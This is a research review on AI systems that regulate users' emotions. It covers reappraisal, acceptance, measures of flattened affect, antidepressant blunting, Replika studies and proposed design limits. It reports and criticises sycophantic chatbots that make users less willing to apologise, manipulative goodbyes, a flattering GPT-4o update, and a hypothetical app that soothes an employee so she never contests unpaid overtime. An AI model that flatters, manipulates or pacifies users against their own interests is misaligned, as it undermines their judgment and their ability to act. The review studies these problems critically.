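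Ford, Feinberg and others returned to the question in *The Political is Personal*. About 200 people kept diaries for two weeks in the first study, and about 800 others kept them for three weeks in the second. On days when people reappraised political events more successfully than usual, they felt better and were less motivated to act. The drop in motivation was tiny, at 0.07 points in the first study and 0.02 in the second for each extra point of success. Further experiments with 922 and 1,277 people gave causal support for the main pattern, so the null results of 2017 may not settle the question.

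Staying politically engaged can itself be distressing. Walker, Son and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, tracked 259 people in two studies, one of which began the day after George Floyd's murder. Political engagement was associated with larger emotional swings, and people with larger swings were more anxious.

### Accepting a feeling without accepting its cause

People can also accept an unpleasant feeling instead of trying to change it. *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts* (Ford, Lam and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies of people's tendency to accept what they feel without judging it. Among 1,003 students, those more accepting of their feelings were less depressed and anxious and more satisfied with their lives. In the second study, 156 women gave a three-minute speech on camera about their qualifications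 for a job, and the more accepting women found the speech less upsetting. In the third, 222 people kept diaries for two weeks. The more accepting people felt less unpleasant emotion during daily stress, which predicted better psychological health six months later.

Accepting a bad feeling can reduce it. Ford and colleagues argue that people who don't judge their feelings are less likely to brood on them or to feel guilty about being angry, so the feeling passes sooner. Acceptance was not linked to weaker pleasant feelings during stress.

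In the student sample asked about both, accepting a situation was unrelated to accepting one's feelings about it, and didn't predict better health. Someone can therefore accept being angry about her working hours without accepting the hours themselves.

The questionnaire measures acceptance by how rarely people tell themselves that they shouldn't feel as they do. Such self-criticism is also common in depression, which could explain part of the correlation. Not all experiments favour acceptance either. In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, people who had accepted their feelings about upsetting material felt worse a week later and reacted more strongly to emotional images. People who had suppressed their feelings reacted less strongly to both unpleasant and pleasant material.

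Ford recommends acceptance to people who want to stay politically active without harming their health, according to the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*. The larger diary study supports the advice on staying active but offers little support for the health benefit. On days when people accepted their feelings more successfully, their motivation to act didn't fall, but their well-being rose by only 0.01 points for each point of success, after controlling for other strategies.

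People's beliefs about emotions may also matter. *Lay Theories About Whether Emotion Helps or Hinders* found that people who see emotions as generally useful are more accepting of their own, get more support from others and have higher well-being over time. A system that treats each dip in mood as a fault to correct could teach its users the opposite, though nobody has tested this.

### Trying hard to be happy

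In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues reported that valuing happiness highly can make people less happy. In a survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more had lower well-being, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In an experiment with 69 women, those who first read an article praising the benefits of happiness enjoyed a cheerful film less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt.

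Both samples were small, and later research has narrowed the claim. A 2015 study led by Brett Ford found that pursuing happiness was linked to lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, with no clear link in Germany. In 2024, Felicia Zerwas and colleagues distinguished wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough. Among the 1,815 people they studied, only the worry was linked to lower well-being.

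A system that steers users toward a pleasant state won't necessarily backfire, but a watch that shows its wearer a mood score of 62 beside a goal of 70 seems more likely to encourage the kind of worry that Zerwas and colleagues describe.

### Matching the help to the situation

In *Regulatory Flexibility*, Bonanno and Burton (2013) criticise researchers for often treating particular strategies for managing emotions as good or bad for everyone. They argue that people cope well when they can read what a situation demands, have several strategies to choose from, and notice when one isn't working. *Flexible Emotion Regulation* describes a supporting experiment in which people who were better at both exaggerating and hiding their emotions on request were less distressed at a later follow-up.

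Chatbots can already suggest many strategies for managing emotions, but it is harder for them to tell what situation a user is in. A pulse of 95 doesn't show whether she is upset about a diagnosis or about an unpaid invoice, which she could do something about tomorrow. A system usually has to ask the user what is causing the distress and whether anyone can change it.

Ford and Troy (2019) distinguish two ways reappraisal can fail. It may not make someone feel better, or it may interfere with another of their goals. A system that measures only mood can detect the first kind of failure but will record the second as a success.

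### An employee soothed every evening

Suppose a payroll clerk works two unpaid hours every weekday because her manager expects it. At $20 an hour, she loses $200 a week, or $5,200 over six months. Each evening she goes home angry and tired.

In the loop equation, the overtime is a repeated shock. Say that her usual level is 60, f is 0.5 and the overtime costs her 6 points at every step. Without a system, her feelings settle at 48. With a system that aims for 60 and pushes with k = 0.3, they settle at

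(0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 − 6) ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 52.5

Suppose she would complain to her manager only if her mood stayed below 50. Without the system, her mood stays at 48 and she complains. If he gives way and the overtime stops, it returns to 60. With the system, it stays at 52.5 and she never complains. The system has raised her mood by 4.5 points but may have kept her from gaining another 7.5 points and the money. These numbers are invented, and the political experiments give reason to doubt that calmer people act less.

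A bad system would detect an employee's anger each evening, suggest slow breathing and remind her that her manager must trust her. Her mood would improve, and the system would learn to do the same the next day. An employer that supplied the app would have little reason to want anything else.

A good system might start the same way, because on the first evening she may be too upset to think. But it would also ask what happened and whether it had happened before, and it would not try to argue her out of being angry. After two weeks, it could tell her that overtime had come up on nine evenings out of ten and ask whether she wanted to do anything about it. If she did, it could help her record her hours, check her contract, find out whether her colleagues have the same problem and draft a message to her manager.

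The system should leave the decision to her. She may be about to leave the job, need a reference, or have good reason to fear dismissal. She also has only partial control, since she can ask for the money but can't make her manager pay. If he refuses and she can't yet afford to leave, the stress becomes less controllable, and reassurance may be the right help in June even though it was a mistake in March.

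### Being told that you were right

People sometimes need to feel guilty. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. In the version released in 2025, 1,604 people took part. Some imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

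This randomised experiment with AI chatbots measured only what people intended just afterwards, not whether they later apologised. It also compared two kinds of AI response, so part of the difference may come from the franker one making people more willing to apologise, rather than the other making them less willing.

The experiments varied whether the AI agreed with people, not whether it comforted them. A chatbot can comfort a man who feels terrible about shouting at his sister and still tell him that he owes her an apology. In practice, comfort and agreement are easy to confuse because agreeing with him is a quick way to make him feel better.

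### Whether private comfort weakens collective action

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google extend this worry from individuals to whole societies. They point out that public crises have often produced shared grief, solidarity and outrage. If people take these feelings to a personal AI instead of sharing them, the public loses some of the emotional pressure that leads to recognition and civic action.

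No study has measured whether AI that soothes people's distress reduces collective action. For this to happen, distress would have to cause collective action, AI would have to reduce the distress or keep it private, and the lost action would have to add up across many people. The first step has reasonable correlational evidence. Ford and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which unpleasant emotion predicted political action better than the belief that something was unjust. But in their own two experiments, people who calmed themselves felt less of the emotion without planning less action, and neither experiment tested an AI calming people.

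The argument that unpleasant feelings are useful is stronger when it concerns what other people learn from them. Suppose ten clerks all work unpaid overtime, and each has an independent 40% chance of mentioning it to a colleague in a given month. The chance that nobody mentions it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If each clerk confides in a chatbot instead and the chance of telling a colleague falls to 10%, the chance that nobody mentions it rises to about 35%. All ten could still be furious, each thinking she was the only one. The month-long ChatGPT trial showed that preferences for confiding can shift towards AI, but it found no clear effect on how much people socialised.

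A chatbot could instead make joint action easier by telling a clerk that her colleagues may have the same claim and helping her write to them. Denton and colleagues also warn that AI could make public emotion more polarised and volatile. Different products could calm people, help them act together, or make their emotions more volatile, so the overall effect on civic life is hard to predict.

### When relief restores the ability to act

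Much distress is useless. A panic attack in a supermarket doesn't mean there is any danger there, and lying awake over an email already sent won't improve it. Grief may have its uses, but it doesn't change what happened. Troy and colleagues' results suggest that skill at reappraisal helps only when the person can't change the cause of the distress.

Strong feelings can also lead people to act badly. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that unpleasant emotion sometimes produces unproductive or violent political action, and that reappraisal could help in those cases. Distress can also stop people from acting at all. Depression often leaves people without the energy to make a phone call, let alone challenge an employer, so a chatbot that eased it might make them more able to change their lives. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the therapy chatbot trials measured symptoms rather than whether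 people then dealt with their problems.

Putting off a feeling is sometimes sensible. *Mechanisms of change for interventions aimed at improving the wellbeing, mental health*, a review of help for children in war zones, describes how avoiding overwhelming feelings in an emergency lets people concentrate on survival and deal with those feelings when they are safer. The review rates the evidence as low because it comes mainly from clinical experience and evaluations of aid programmes. In a milder case, the payroll clerk will probably write a better letter about her overtime after eight hours' sleep than after three, and a breathing exercise at midnight may help her sleep.

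## Whether flattened affect is a warning sign

A system that soothed useful worry along with useless panic could leave people calm but numb. Some patients say antidepressants have this effect, dulling their response to good news as well as bad. A system that estimates feelings all day might detect early that a user's ups and downs have shrunk, but that alone wouldn't show that the user is numb, because feelings also become steadier when life is going well.

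None of the studies below followed users of a fully continuous system. One followed people who use an AI companion. The others concern everyday moods and antidepressants, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Three meanings of "flat"

| | What it is | How to detect it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low variability | Feelings that stay close to the person's average | Ask for ratings many times | A quiet week |
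| Emotional blunting | A felt loss of strength in both pleasant and unpleasant emotions | Ask the person | Welcome relief during a crisis |
| Reduced expression | A face and voice that show little | Watch and listen | Someone staying composed at work |

Clinicians use "flat affect" for reduced expression, whereas flattened affect here means unusually low variability in what people feel. Reduced expression, low variability and emotional blunting can each occur without the others. Gross's volunteers who hid their disgust at a film of an amputation showed little of it but felt as much as the other volunteers. Someone on a pleasant, uneventful holiday has low variability without being blunted, and a blunted person going through a divorce may still have fairly variable moods.

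Flat readings may also come from a system that measures emotion poorly. When a model can't tell how emotionally aroused someone is, its safest guess is close to that person's average. If a developer tuned a model to minimise squared error, and its estimates correlated 0.24 with people's own ratings, as PAIR's did for arousal, the estimates would vary only about a quarter as much as the ratings. Anyone checking for flattened affect therefore needs the person's own ratings as well as the system's estimates.

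### Spread, instability and inertia

Researchers who collect repeated ratings usually calculate three measures from them:

standard deviation = √(average squared distance of the ratings from the person's own mean)

MSSD = average of (next rating − present rating)²

autocorrelation = correlation between each rating and the one before it

The standard deviation measures variability, the mean squared successive difference (MSSD) measures emotional instability, and the autocorrelation measures emotional inertia. Researchers also use the first two outside psychiatry. *Ecological momentary assessment to uncover affect dynamics in patients with hereditary angioedema*, for instance, uses both to study people with a rare swelling disorder.

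The order of the ratings affects instability and inertia but not the standard deviation. In this invented example, two people give the same six ratings in different orders.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | MSSD | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 60, 60, 60 | 10 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 40, 60, 40, 60, 40, 60 | 10 | 400 | −0.8 |

The first person had a bad morning and a good afternoon, while the second swung back and forth all day. In a long record from a simple model such as the loop equation, the three measures are linked:

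MSSD = 2 × variance × (1 − autocorrelation)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A wider spread makes the jumps between ratings larger, and stronger inertia makes them smaller.

### People with steadier feelings tend to be better off

*The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being* (2015), a meta-analysis of 79 articles covering 11,381 people, found that people with steadier feelings were better off on average. We would expect the opposite if flattened affect were generally a bad sign.

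| Measure of emotional change | Correlation with well-being |
|---|---|
| Variability | −0.18 |
| Instability | −0.21 |
| Inertia | −0.15 |

People with lower well-being had feelings that varied more, shifted more abruptly and lingered longer. These links were stronger for unpleasant emotions than for pleasant ones.

Instability and inertia both go with low well-being. The same person can be high in both because, although inertia makes jumps smaller, a wide spread can outweigh that effect. For example, a person with a standard deviation of 10 and an autocorrelation of 0.3 has an MSSD of 140, while a person with a standard deviation of 13 and an autocorrelation of 0.4 has an MSSD of about 203. The second person has greater spread, inertia and instability.

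These correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 4% of the differences in well-being between people. They also describe a straight-line trend, which could miss harm that affects only the few people whose feelings vary least. Still, the results count against treating low variability on its own as a sign of harm.

### What the extra measures add

People who often feel bad tend to have more variable unpleasant feelings, partly because of how rating scales work. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone whose sadness never rises above 5 can't have a standard deviation much above 2.5, so her low variability shows only that she is rarely sad.

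In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) therefore asked what measures of emotional change add beyond people's average feelings. They pooled 15 datasets with 1,777 people, calculated 16 measures for each person, and tried to predict depressive symptoms, life satisfaction and symptoms of borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and rapidly shifting emotions. The table shows how much of the variation between people each set of measures explained.

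| | Average feelings only | Averages and standard deviations | All 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

The extra measures sometimes made the predictions slightly worse because the researchers tested each prediction on people they had left out of the calculation. Average feelings were enough to predict depression and life satisfaction. Standard deviations helped only with borderline symptoms. Even for these, the MSSD, which is the usual measure for that condition, added nothing useful because it largely repeated what the averages and standard deviations had already captured.

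A company that wants to know whether its users are well should therefore look first at how good or bad they feel on average. However, Dejonckheere and colleagues had to leave out 12 people whose ratings of pleasant or unpleasant feelings never changed, because several of the measures can't be calculated for them. Some of these people may have been tapping the same answer to get rid of the prompt, but others may have had the flattened affect that a warning sign is meant to detect.

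The study also collected ratings without regard to what had just happened. Critics replied that ratings from ordinary moments can miss how people respond to important events, and that recovery from those events may be more informative than an average. After a stressful laboratory task, for example, depressed people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol take longer to fall, even when their overall levels resemble other people's. The critics agreed that researchers should test the average first and add more complicated measures only if they improve on it.

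An earlier pair of experiments supports the critics. In daily life, a person's dread may last because she is slow to recover or because the threat is still there. In *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens (2016) separated these causes by showing 100 students, and then another 202, the same ten film clips in the same order. The students rated their feelings 21 times, including after a short rest following each clip. Those whose feelings carried over more from one rating to the next had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for the average and spread of their ratings. The link was stronger for unpleasant feelings, and it appeared more consistently for problems such as depressive symptoms than for life satisfaction.

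This is only a correlation among students watching films, but it suggests that someone looking for warning signs should check whether a person's feelings still respond to events, which a standard deviation doesn't measure.

### Three ways a system could change the pattern

The loop equation shows how a system would affect these measures. In the employee example, f = 0.5 and hourly events have a standard deviation of 10 points. The system's target is her usual level, and its sensor is perfect. The last column is the square root of the MSSD, which is roughly the size of a typical change from one hour to the next.

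| | Standard deviation | Inertia | Typical jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 11.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Faster recovery (k = 0.4) | 10.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
| Reactions half as strong | 5.8 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Overcorrection (k = 1.2) | 14.0 | −0.7 | 25.8 |

Faster recovery barely reduces the spread of a user's moods, and it makes the jumps between them bigger, because a feeling that used to fade over several hours now disappears in one. People with unstable moods tend to be unhappy, but that correlation compares different people, so it can't show what a change means for one person. A researcher who relied on it alone might conclude that the system was harming the user.

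If an AI system overcorrects a user's emotions, it makes them swing. Suppose a user feels 10 points below her usual level and would recover 5 points on her own. If the system adds another 12, she ends up 7 points above her usual level. An hour later, the system pushes her back down too far.

In this model, faster recovery alone cannot bring the standard deviation of her feelings below 10, because the system doesn't respond to an event until an hour later. A standard deviation of 5.8 must therefore mean that events affect her less or that fewer things are happening to her. If the events stayed the same size, there would have to be three-quarters fewer of them to halve the standard deviation. That could happen to someone who stopped seeing friends, which would be a separate problem.

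However, the limit of 10 depends on the hourly step. Suppose the same system acts every five minutes, as Affective Agent was designed to, and smaller events arrive at that pace but produce the same overall spread. With k = 0.4 at each step, faster recovery alone reduces the standard deviation from 11.5 to 4.5. Her reactions are as strong as before but end within minutes.

Inertia, the correlation between her feelings from one hour to the next, helps to separate the two cases. The five-minute system lowers it from 0.5 to almost zero, whereas weaker reactions leave it at 0.5. Low variability is therefore more suspicious when inertia hasn't changed. Careless answers also lower the measured inertia, so this check works only if she rates her feelings fairly accurately.

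A more direct check is to ask her how she feels straight after a known event. The next table uses the hourly version of the model to show how far below her usual level she falls after bad news that would normally lower her mood by 20 points.

| | Straight away | After one hour | After two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Faster recovery (k = 0.4) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Reactions half as strong | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

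Two hours later, her rating would be close to her usual level in all three cases, so only the first rating shows whether the news still affected her.

### What antidepressant blunting can teach

Antidepressants are the most familiar example of something people take to feel better that may also weaken their good feelings. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reviews evidence that blunting is common among patients who take these drugs, particularly selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most widely used type, and a related group that also acts on noradrenaline. Estimates usually range from about 40% to over 60% of patients. One survey found blunting in about 60% of 1,829 people, and another in 71% of 953.

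Those two surveys may overstate the problem, as De las Cuevas acknowledges, because people with side effects have more reason to answer a survey about them and may remember them better. Reported rates also depend on how researchers measure blunting. According to *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, studies using the same questionnaire have reported rates from 25% to 91%, partly because some rely on one screening question and others on a cut-off score. Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues (2024) used a single screening question for their main result in *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting*, and some of them worked for the drug companies Takeda and Lundbeck.

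It is also hard to tell how much of the blunting comes from the drugs, because depression itself can make people feel numb. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* summarises a survey in which almost three-quarters of patients in the acute phase of depression reported severe blunting, compared with a quarter of those in remission. That difference suggests that the illness causes much of the blunting. About 56% of patients blamed their depression, and 45% thought their medication was affecting their emotions for the worse. Over a third had stopped taking their medication or were considering stopping.

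Giving the drug to healthy people avoids this problem. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 32 volunteers the SSRI escitalopram and 34 a placebo for at least three weeks. A staff member assigned people to the groups partly at random while keeping the groups similar in age, sex and IQ. The volunteers then did a set of tests, including one that required them to learn from feedback which choice was better and adapt when that changed.

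The main result concerned reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly people act on what rewards and punishments have taught them. Models of such choices typically use an equation like this one:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sensitivity × (value of A − value of B)))

Suppose two people have both learned that A is better than B by 0.5. One has a sensitivity of 4 and chooses A 88% of the time, while the other has a sensitivity of 2 and chooses it 73% of the time. The second person has learned the same thing but cares less about it, which at least resembles blunting.

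People taking escitalopram had lower sensitivity, but their speed of learning did not clearly differ. In a second task, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward. Langley and colleagues suggest that this may be the blunting patients report.

The trial doesn't show that the volunteers felt blunted. On the questionnaires after treatment, the only difference between the groups was that people taking the drug had more trouble reaching orgasm. The difference in sensitivity in the first task barely met a 90% credibility threshold, which is looser than the usual 95%, and error counts showed no difference. 53% of the drug group thought they were taking escitalopram, compared with 16% of the placebo group, so some people on the drug had probably noticed its side effects.

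In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 64 volunteers from the same trial while they played for small wins and losses. This time, the drug slowed learning from punishment. When the volunteers were playing for rewards, it also weakened activity in a part of the brain that may help to register how much an outcome is worth. The drug weakened some response to feedback in both papers, but not the same one, and the papers can't count as independent confirmation because their data come from the same people.

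Escitalopram acts on serotonin all day, whatever is happening, and also affects sexual function. A chatbot affects feelings through words, and its user can close it or argue with it. The escitalopram trial does not imply that soothing conversations weaken people's sensitivity to reward. A room that adjusts itself all day is a little more like a drug, because it works without the person's effort, but changing the lights is still very different from changing brain chemistry.

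De las Cuevas notes that blunting often persists in patients whose depression has lifted by the usual standards. Similarly, an AI system evaluated by how much distress its users report could record a success when a user no longer felt miserable, and miss that she no longer looked forward to anything. Patients also differ in how they judge blunting, and the same person may welcome it during a crisis but find it alienating a year later, when she no longer needs the protection.

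### Emotional language among Replika users

The closest evidence on AI concerns what people write. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit posts by Replika users, identified by phrases such as "my Replika". It compares each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

They then matched 1,984 of these users with three groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI. The matching used earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of poor mental health. To estimate Replika's effect, the researchers calculated

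effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

As a made-up example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. The table gives the published estimates, in per cent.

| Replika users compared with | Emotional words | Posts that sounded lonely | Posts that sounded suicidal |
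|---|---|---|---|
| Users of general chatbots | +0.27 (significance unclear) | +0.58 | +1.39 |
| Users of voice assistants | +0.23 | +0.58 | +0.95 |
| People who didn't post about AI | +0.30 (not significant) | +0.44 | +0.61 |

The difference in emotional words (first row) is marked as significant in the paper's table but described in the text as not significant. Either way, none of these results look like flattening, since Replika users wrote more about painful feelings and their emotional vocabulary did not shrink.

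The increase in lonely and suicidal language is worrying, but Replika may not have caused it. People often try a companion chatbot because something has just gone wrong, and matching users on the previous year's posts would hardly account for a breakup last week. One man interviewed for the same study had modelled his chatbot on a girlfriend he had lost. Some of the sadness may also have been about Replika itself, since the company removed erotic role play in February 2023 and the researchers searched for users who had posted from that January onwards.

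The study provides even less evidence about flattened affect, because it counted words and did not measure feelings or how much they varied. Someone who feels numb may write about it at length, which would raise the number of emotional words. Yuan and colleagues also averaged each person's posts over a year, which hides any ups and downs during that year.

The chatbot trials described in earlier sections mostly reported changes in average mood, loneliness or symptoms. Some may already have data that would better test for flattened affect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to personal topics rated their mood before each of about 20 conversations. Researchers could use those ratings to check whether mood varied less from day to day among people with warm chatbots than among people with cold ones. This would still test short daily chats rather than continuous management.

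### Telling calm from blunting

Low variability alone is weak evidence, so it makes more sense to look for several signs together. The four signs below are inferences from research on mood and medication, and researchers still need to test them on users of AI systems.

The clearest warning sign is a loss of pleasure as well as pain. If a system has helped the employee with her dread, she should still enjoy an evening with friends. Similarly, people who accepted their feelings felt less distress under stress but no less pleasure. Anyone checking for blunting should ask about pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, because a single mood score can't show whether both have faded. De las Cuevas explains how blunting differs from conditions that resemble it.

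| | Pleasant feelings | Unpleasant feelings | If the dose is lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting | Weaker | Weaker | May improve |
| Remaining depression | Weaker | Persist | May get worse |
| Anhedonia (loss of pleasure) | Much weaker or absent | Vary | Unpredictable |
| Apathy (loss of motivation) | Present but motivate little | Vary | May improve |

Patients won't fit these rows neatly, and several of the conditions can occur together. But someone who still feels miserable and no longer feels pleasure is more likely to be depressed than emotionally blunted, and may need more help rather than less.

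A weak response to a major event is another warning sign. Most people feel something when a parent dies or a child is born, so a flat response then is more informative than one on an ordinary day. Illness can also cause a flat response. *Effects of daily events on mood states in major depressive disorder* (2003) found that depressed people reacted less than healthy people to minor bad events, though they reacted more to good ones. Grief can also be delayed, so one flat rating on the day of a funeral is weak evidence.

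The person's own complaint deserves particular weight, because blunting is by definition something people feel. If she says she isn't herself any more, steady ratings are no reason to doubt her. The absence of a complaint is weaker evidence that she is unaffected. De las Cuevas warns that patients may play blunting down, get used to it or struggle to put it into words, and recommends neutral, open questions. "Have your feelings changed since you started using this?" is better than "Do you feel calmer?", because the second question invites her to treat numbness as a success.

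Pausing the system can help show whether it caused the flattened affect. If the user's joys and sorrows both return, the system was probably weakening them. If nothing changes, the cause may be illness or an uneventful life, or the system's effect may take longer to wear off. If only dread returns, the system was relieving it without dulling the user's other emotions, although the user may not have learned to manage the dread alone.

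One person's ratings can reveal only large changes. Four ratings a day for a week would give 28 ratings, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about a quarter. Comparing a week with the system to a week without it would probably reveal that her reactions had halved, but it would not reveal the small change from 11.5 to 10.1 that faster recovery produced in the hourly model. Missed prompts would make the comparison less precise.

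A pause can also cause feelings of its own. People in the month-long trial grew sadder as their conversations with the AI came to an end, and someone who misses her chatbot may seem to have regained her emotional responses. Researchers could avoid this problem with systems that work in the background. If the wearer agreed beforehand, they could switch off the automatic lighting and sound in randomly chosen weeks without telling her which ones, then compare how she reacted to good and bad news when the system was on and when it was off.

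## Design limits and the evidence for each

Researchers and AI companies have proposed many limits on systems that manage feelings, from letting users choose the goal to shutting a service down gradually. No trial has tested any of these limits on a system that works continuously. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments with AI chatbots, and some limits are supported only by analogy or argument.

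### Letting the user set the goal

Under this limit, the employee would tell the system what she wants from it, such as calming down, preparing for her meeting or just being heard. She could change this goal at any time, and the system would occasionally check that the goal still suited her.

The evidence for letting users set a system's emotional goal is by analogy with experiments, such as Tamir's, in which the feelings people wanted depended on what they were about to do. Nobody has compared a system whose users set the goal with one whose developers set it.

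Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, propose a way to check whether users stay in charge. For each decision that involves the user's values, a researcher answers three questions with 1 for yes or 0 for no, and multiplies the answers:

score = (she asked for or agreed to the guidance) × (her goals shaped it) × (she judged it before acting)

The score is 0 if the employee sends the chatbot's draft to her manager without reading it, even if she asked for help and the chatbot worked from her goal. This is a strict test, because one careless moment gets the same score as a chatbot that never asked what she wanted.

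The main drawback of letting users choose the system's goal is the effort it takes. Many people will keep the company's default, so the default matters almost as much as the ability to choose. People can also choose goals that are bad for them.

### Asking before acting

One design limit is to require the system to ask the user before it dims the lights or starts a breathing exercise. Asking matters because even if a watch is right 80% of the time, about 35 of its 50 daily alarms would be false. If the system asks first, a false alarm interrupts the user but doesn't trigger an unwanted intervention. However, few people would put up with 50 questions a day.

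Suppose instead that the watch asks only after two alarms in a row, and that its errors on the two readings are independent. Out of 1,000 moments, it would detect 64 of the 100 in which she is distressed and give 36 false alarms. About 64% of its questions would then be justified, compared with 31% before, and she would get about 19 questions a day. But the watch would miss more distress. In practice, its errors would also often repeat, because a cup of coffee, for example, raises the pulse for longer than the five minutes between readings.

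Chatbots can also ask permission before using what they remember. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person who used chatbots for venting and advice said memories would be more acceptable if the chatbot asked first. Another wanted to mark stored information as wrong or out of date, but did not request confirmation each time. Two people can't show what most users want, but their answers suggest letting users choose whether the chatbot asks first.

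Shi and colleagues would also require chatbots to notify users when a conversation about a task turns emotional. This could help people notice a habit forming, but it could also feel like a rebuff to someone who has just admitted that she is frightened. Nobody has tested such notifications.

### Help that fades as skill grows

In the first week, a system might guide the employee step by step through another way of seeing her meeting. Later it would ask what had helped before, and eventually it would wait for her to ask for help. Results from the students who trained with heart-rate feedback, and from the Chinese students who used a chatbot for a week, give some reason to think that benefits can last after the help ends. But no published trial appears to have compared gradually reducing support with keeping it constant.

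Researchers rarely collect the necessary data. Wang and colleagues coded the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional dialogue. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed mainly at relief. None of the 91 appeared to measure users' own abilities or follow users over the long term, although a paper may include measures that its abstract doesn't mention.

Wang and colleagues also used AI to label 300 supportive messages from a dataset that researchers use to build such systems. Generic suggestions made up 22% of the messages, while 4% helped someone reinterpret a situation and 6.7% built confidence. A model trained on these conversations would be given more examples of advice than of teaching a skill.

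To track dependence, they suggest this measure:

reliance = upsetting episodes taken to the system ÷ all upsetting episodes

If the employee has ten bad evenings in March and talks to the chatbot about six, handles three alone and calls a friend about one, her reliance is 0.6. A rise to 0.9 in June would be a reason to encourage more independence. But the system only has data on the episodes she brings to it, so she would have to report the others.

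Fading, or gradually reducing support, also risks withdrawing help from people who still need it. Someone with lasting depression may learn slowly or relapse, so the system should reduce support according to the person's skill rather than on a fixed schedule.

### Rewarding benefit instead of engagement

Shi and colleagues want regulators to make companies separate emotional support from engagement measures such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. Companies would then have to judge this support by something else, such as whether users say a month later that it helped.

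There is good evidence that users' immediate reactions mislead developers. The GPT-4o update showed how user ratings could contribute to flattery, and the early appeal of warm chatbots faded in a month-long randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trial supports using longer-term measures, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them would leave people better off.

Companies would lose a cheap signal of whether a product is useful, because people stop using products that aren't. They would also have to pay for follow-up surveys that many users would ignore.

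### Letting people leave

A simpler rule is that when someone says goodbye, the chatbot says goodbye back. De Freitas and colleagues' randomised experiment on manipulative goodbyes directly supports this rule, and Flourish shows that a companion app can follow it.

Users lose almost nothing under this limit. It needs one exception. If someone hints at suicide while signing off, the chatbot should offer a crisis line before the conversation ends.

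### Limiting warmth

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the most direct test of this limit. Warmth made people want more AI companionship but didn't improve their health. It also raised their impression that AI is conscious by 11 points out of 100, and their belief that it really is conscious by about 5 points.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), so toning down a very warm chatbot to that level might make people more attached to it. The trial suggests that a chatbot would have to be close to neutral to avoid this. Making it much colder also worsens people's mood, both after conversations and after saying goodbye.

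Developers have instead been making models more relationship-seeking. Among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored, this trait rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

The trial can't show which part of warmth matters, because it changed humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment together. Claims of feelings and a personal past seem the best features to limit first, because a chatbot can be kind to someone who has had a terrible day without telling her that it missed her.

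### Pointing users to other people

A chatbot could occasionally suggest that the employee tell a friend about Thursday, or help her write the message. Shi and colleagues propose regular prompts of this kind. They cite the shift away from human confidants in their 28-day ChatGPT trial, and their other experiments suggest that even one good conversation with a person might help reverse it.

This is randomised evidence of the problem, but nobody has shown that prompts solve it. Users may learn to ignore a prompt that appears every week. If a user has just described a violent partner, a prompt to talk to those closest to her could be dangerous. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a badly timed suggestion to reconnect can disrupt support. A chatbot should therefore first ask whether there is anyone she trusts.

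### The dispute over memory

Shi and colleagues also want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. They argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. This is plausible, since people become close to friends partly because friends remember what they were told.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) gives the idea some correlational support. People who felt that an AI remembered them well in one session tended to disclose more deeply in the next. But people who enjoyed a session also rated the AI's memory more highly and disclosed more the next time, so some may have disclosed more because they were coming to like the AI.

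Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an AI with or without memory and found that memory had no effect on most outcomes. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. But memory did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or their emotional and social health. It moved them about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, compared with more than 14 points for warmth.

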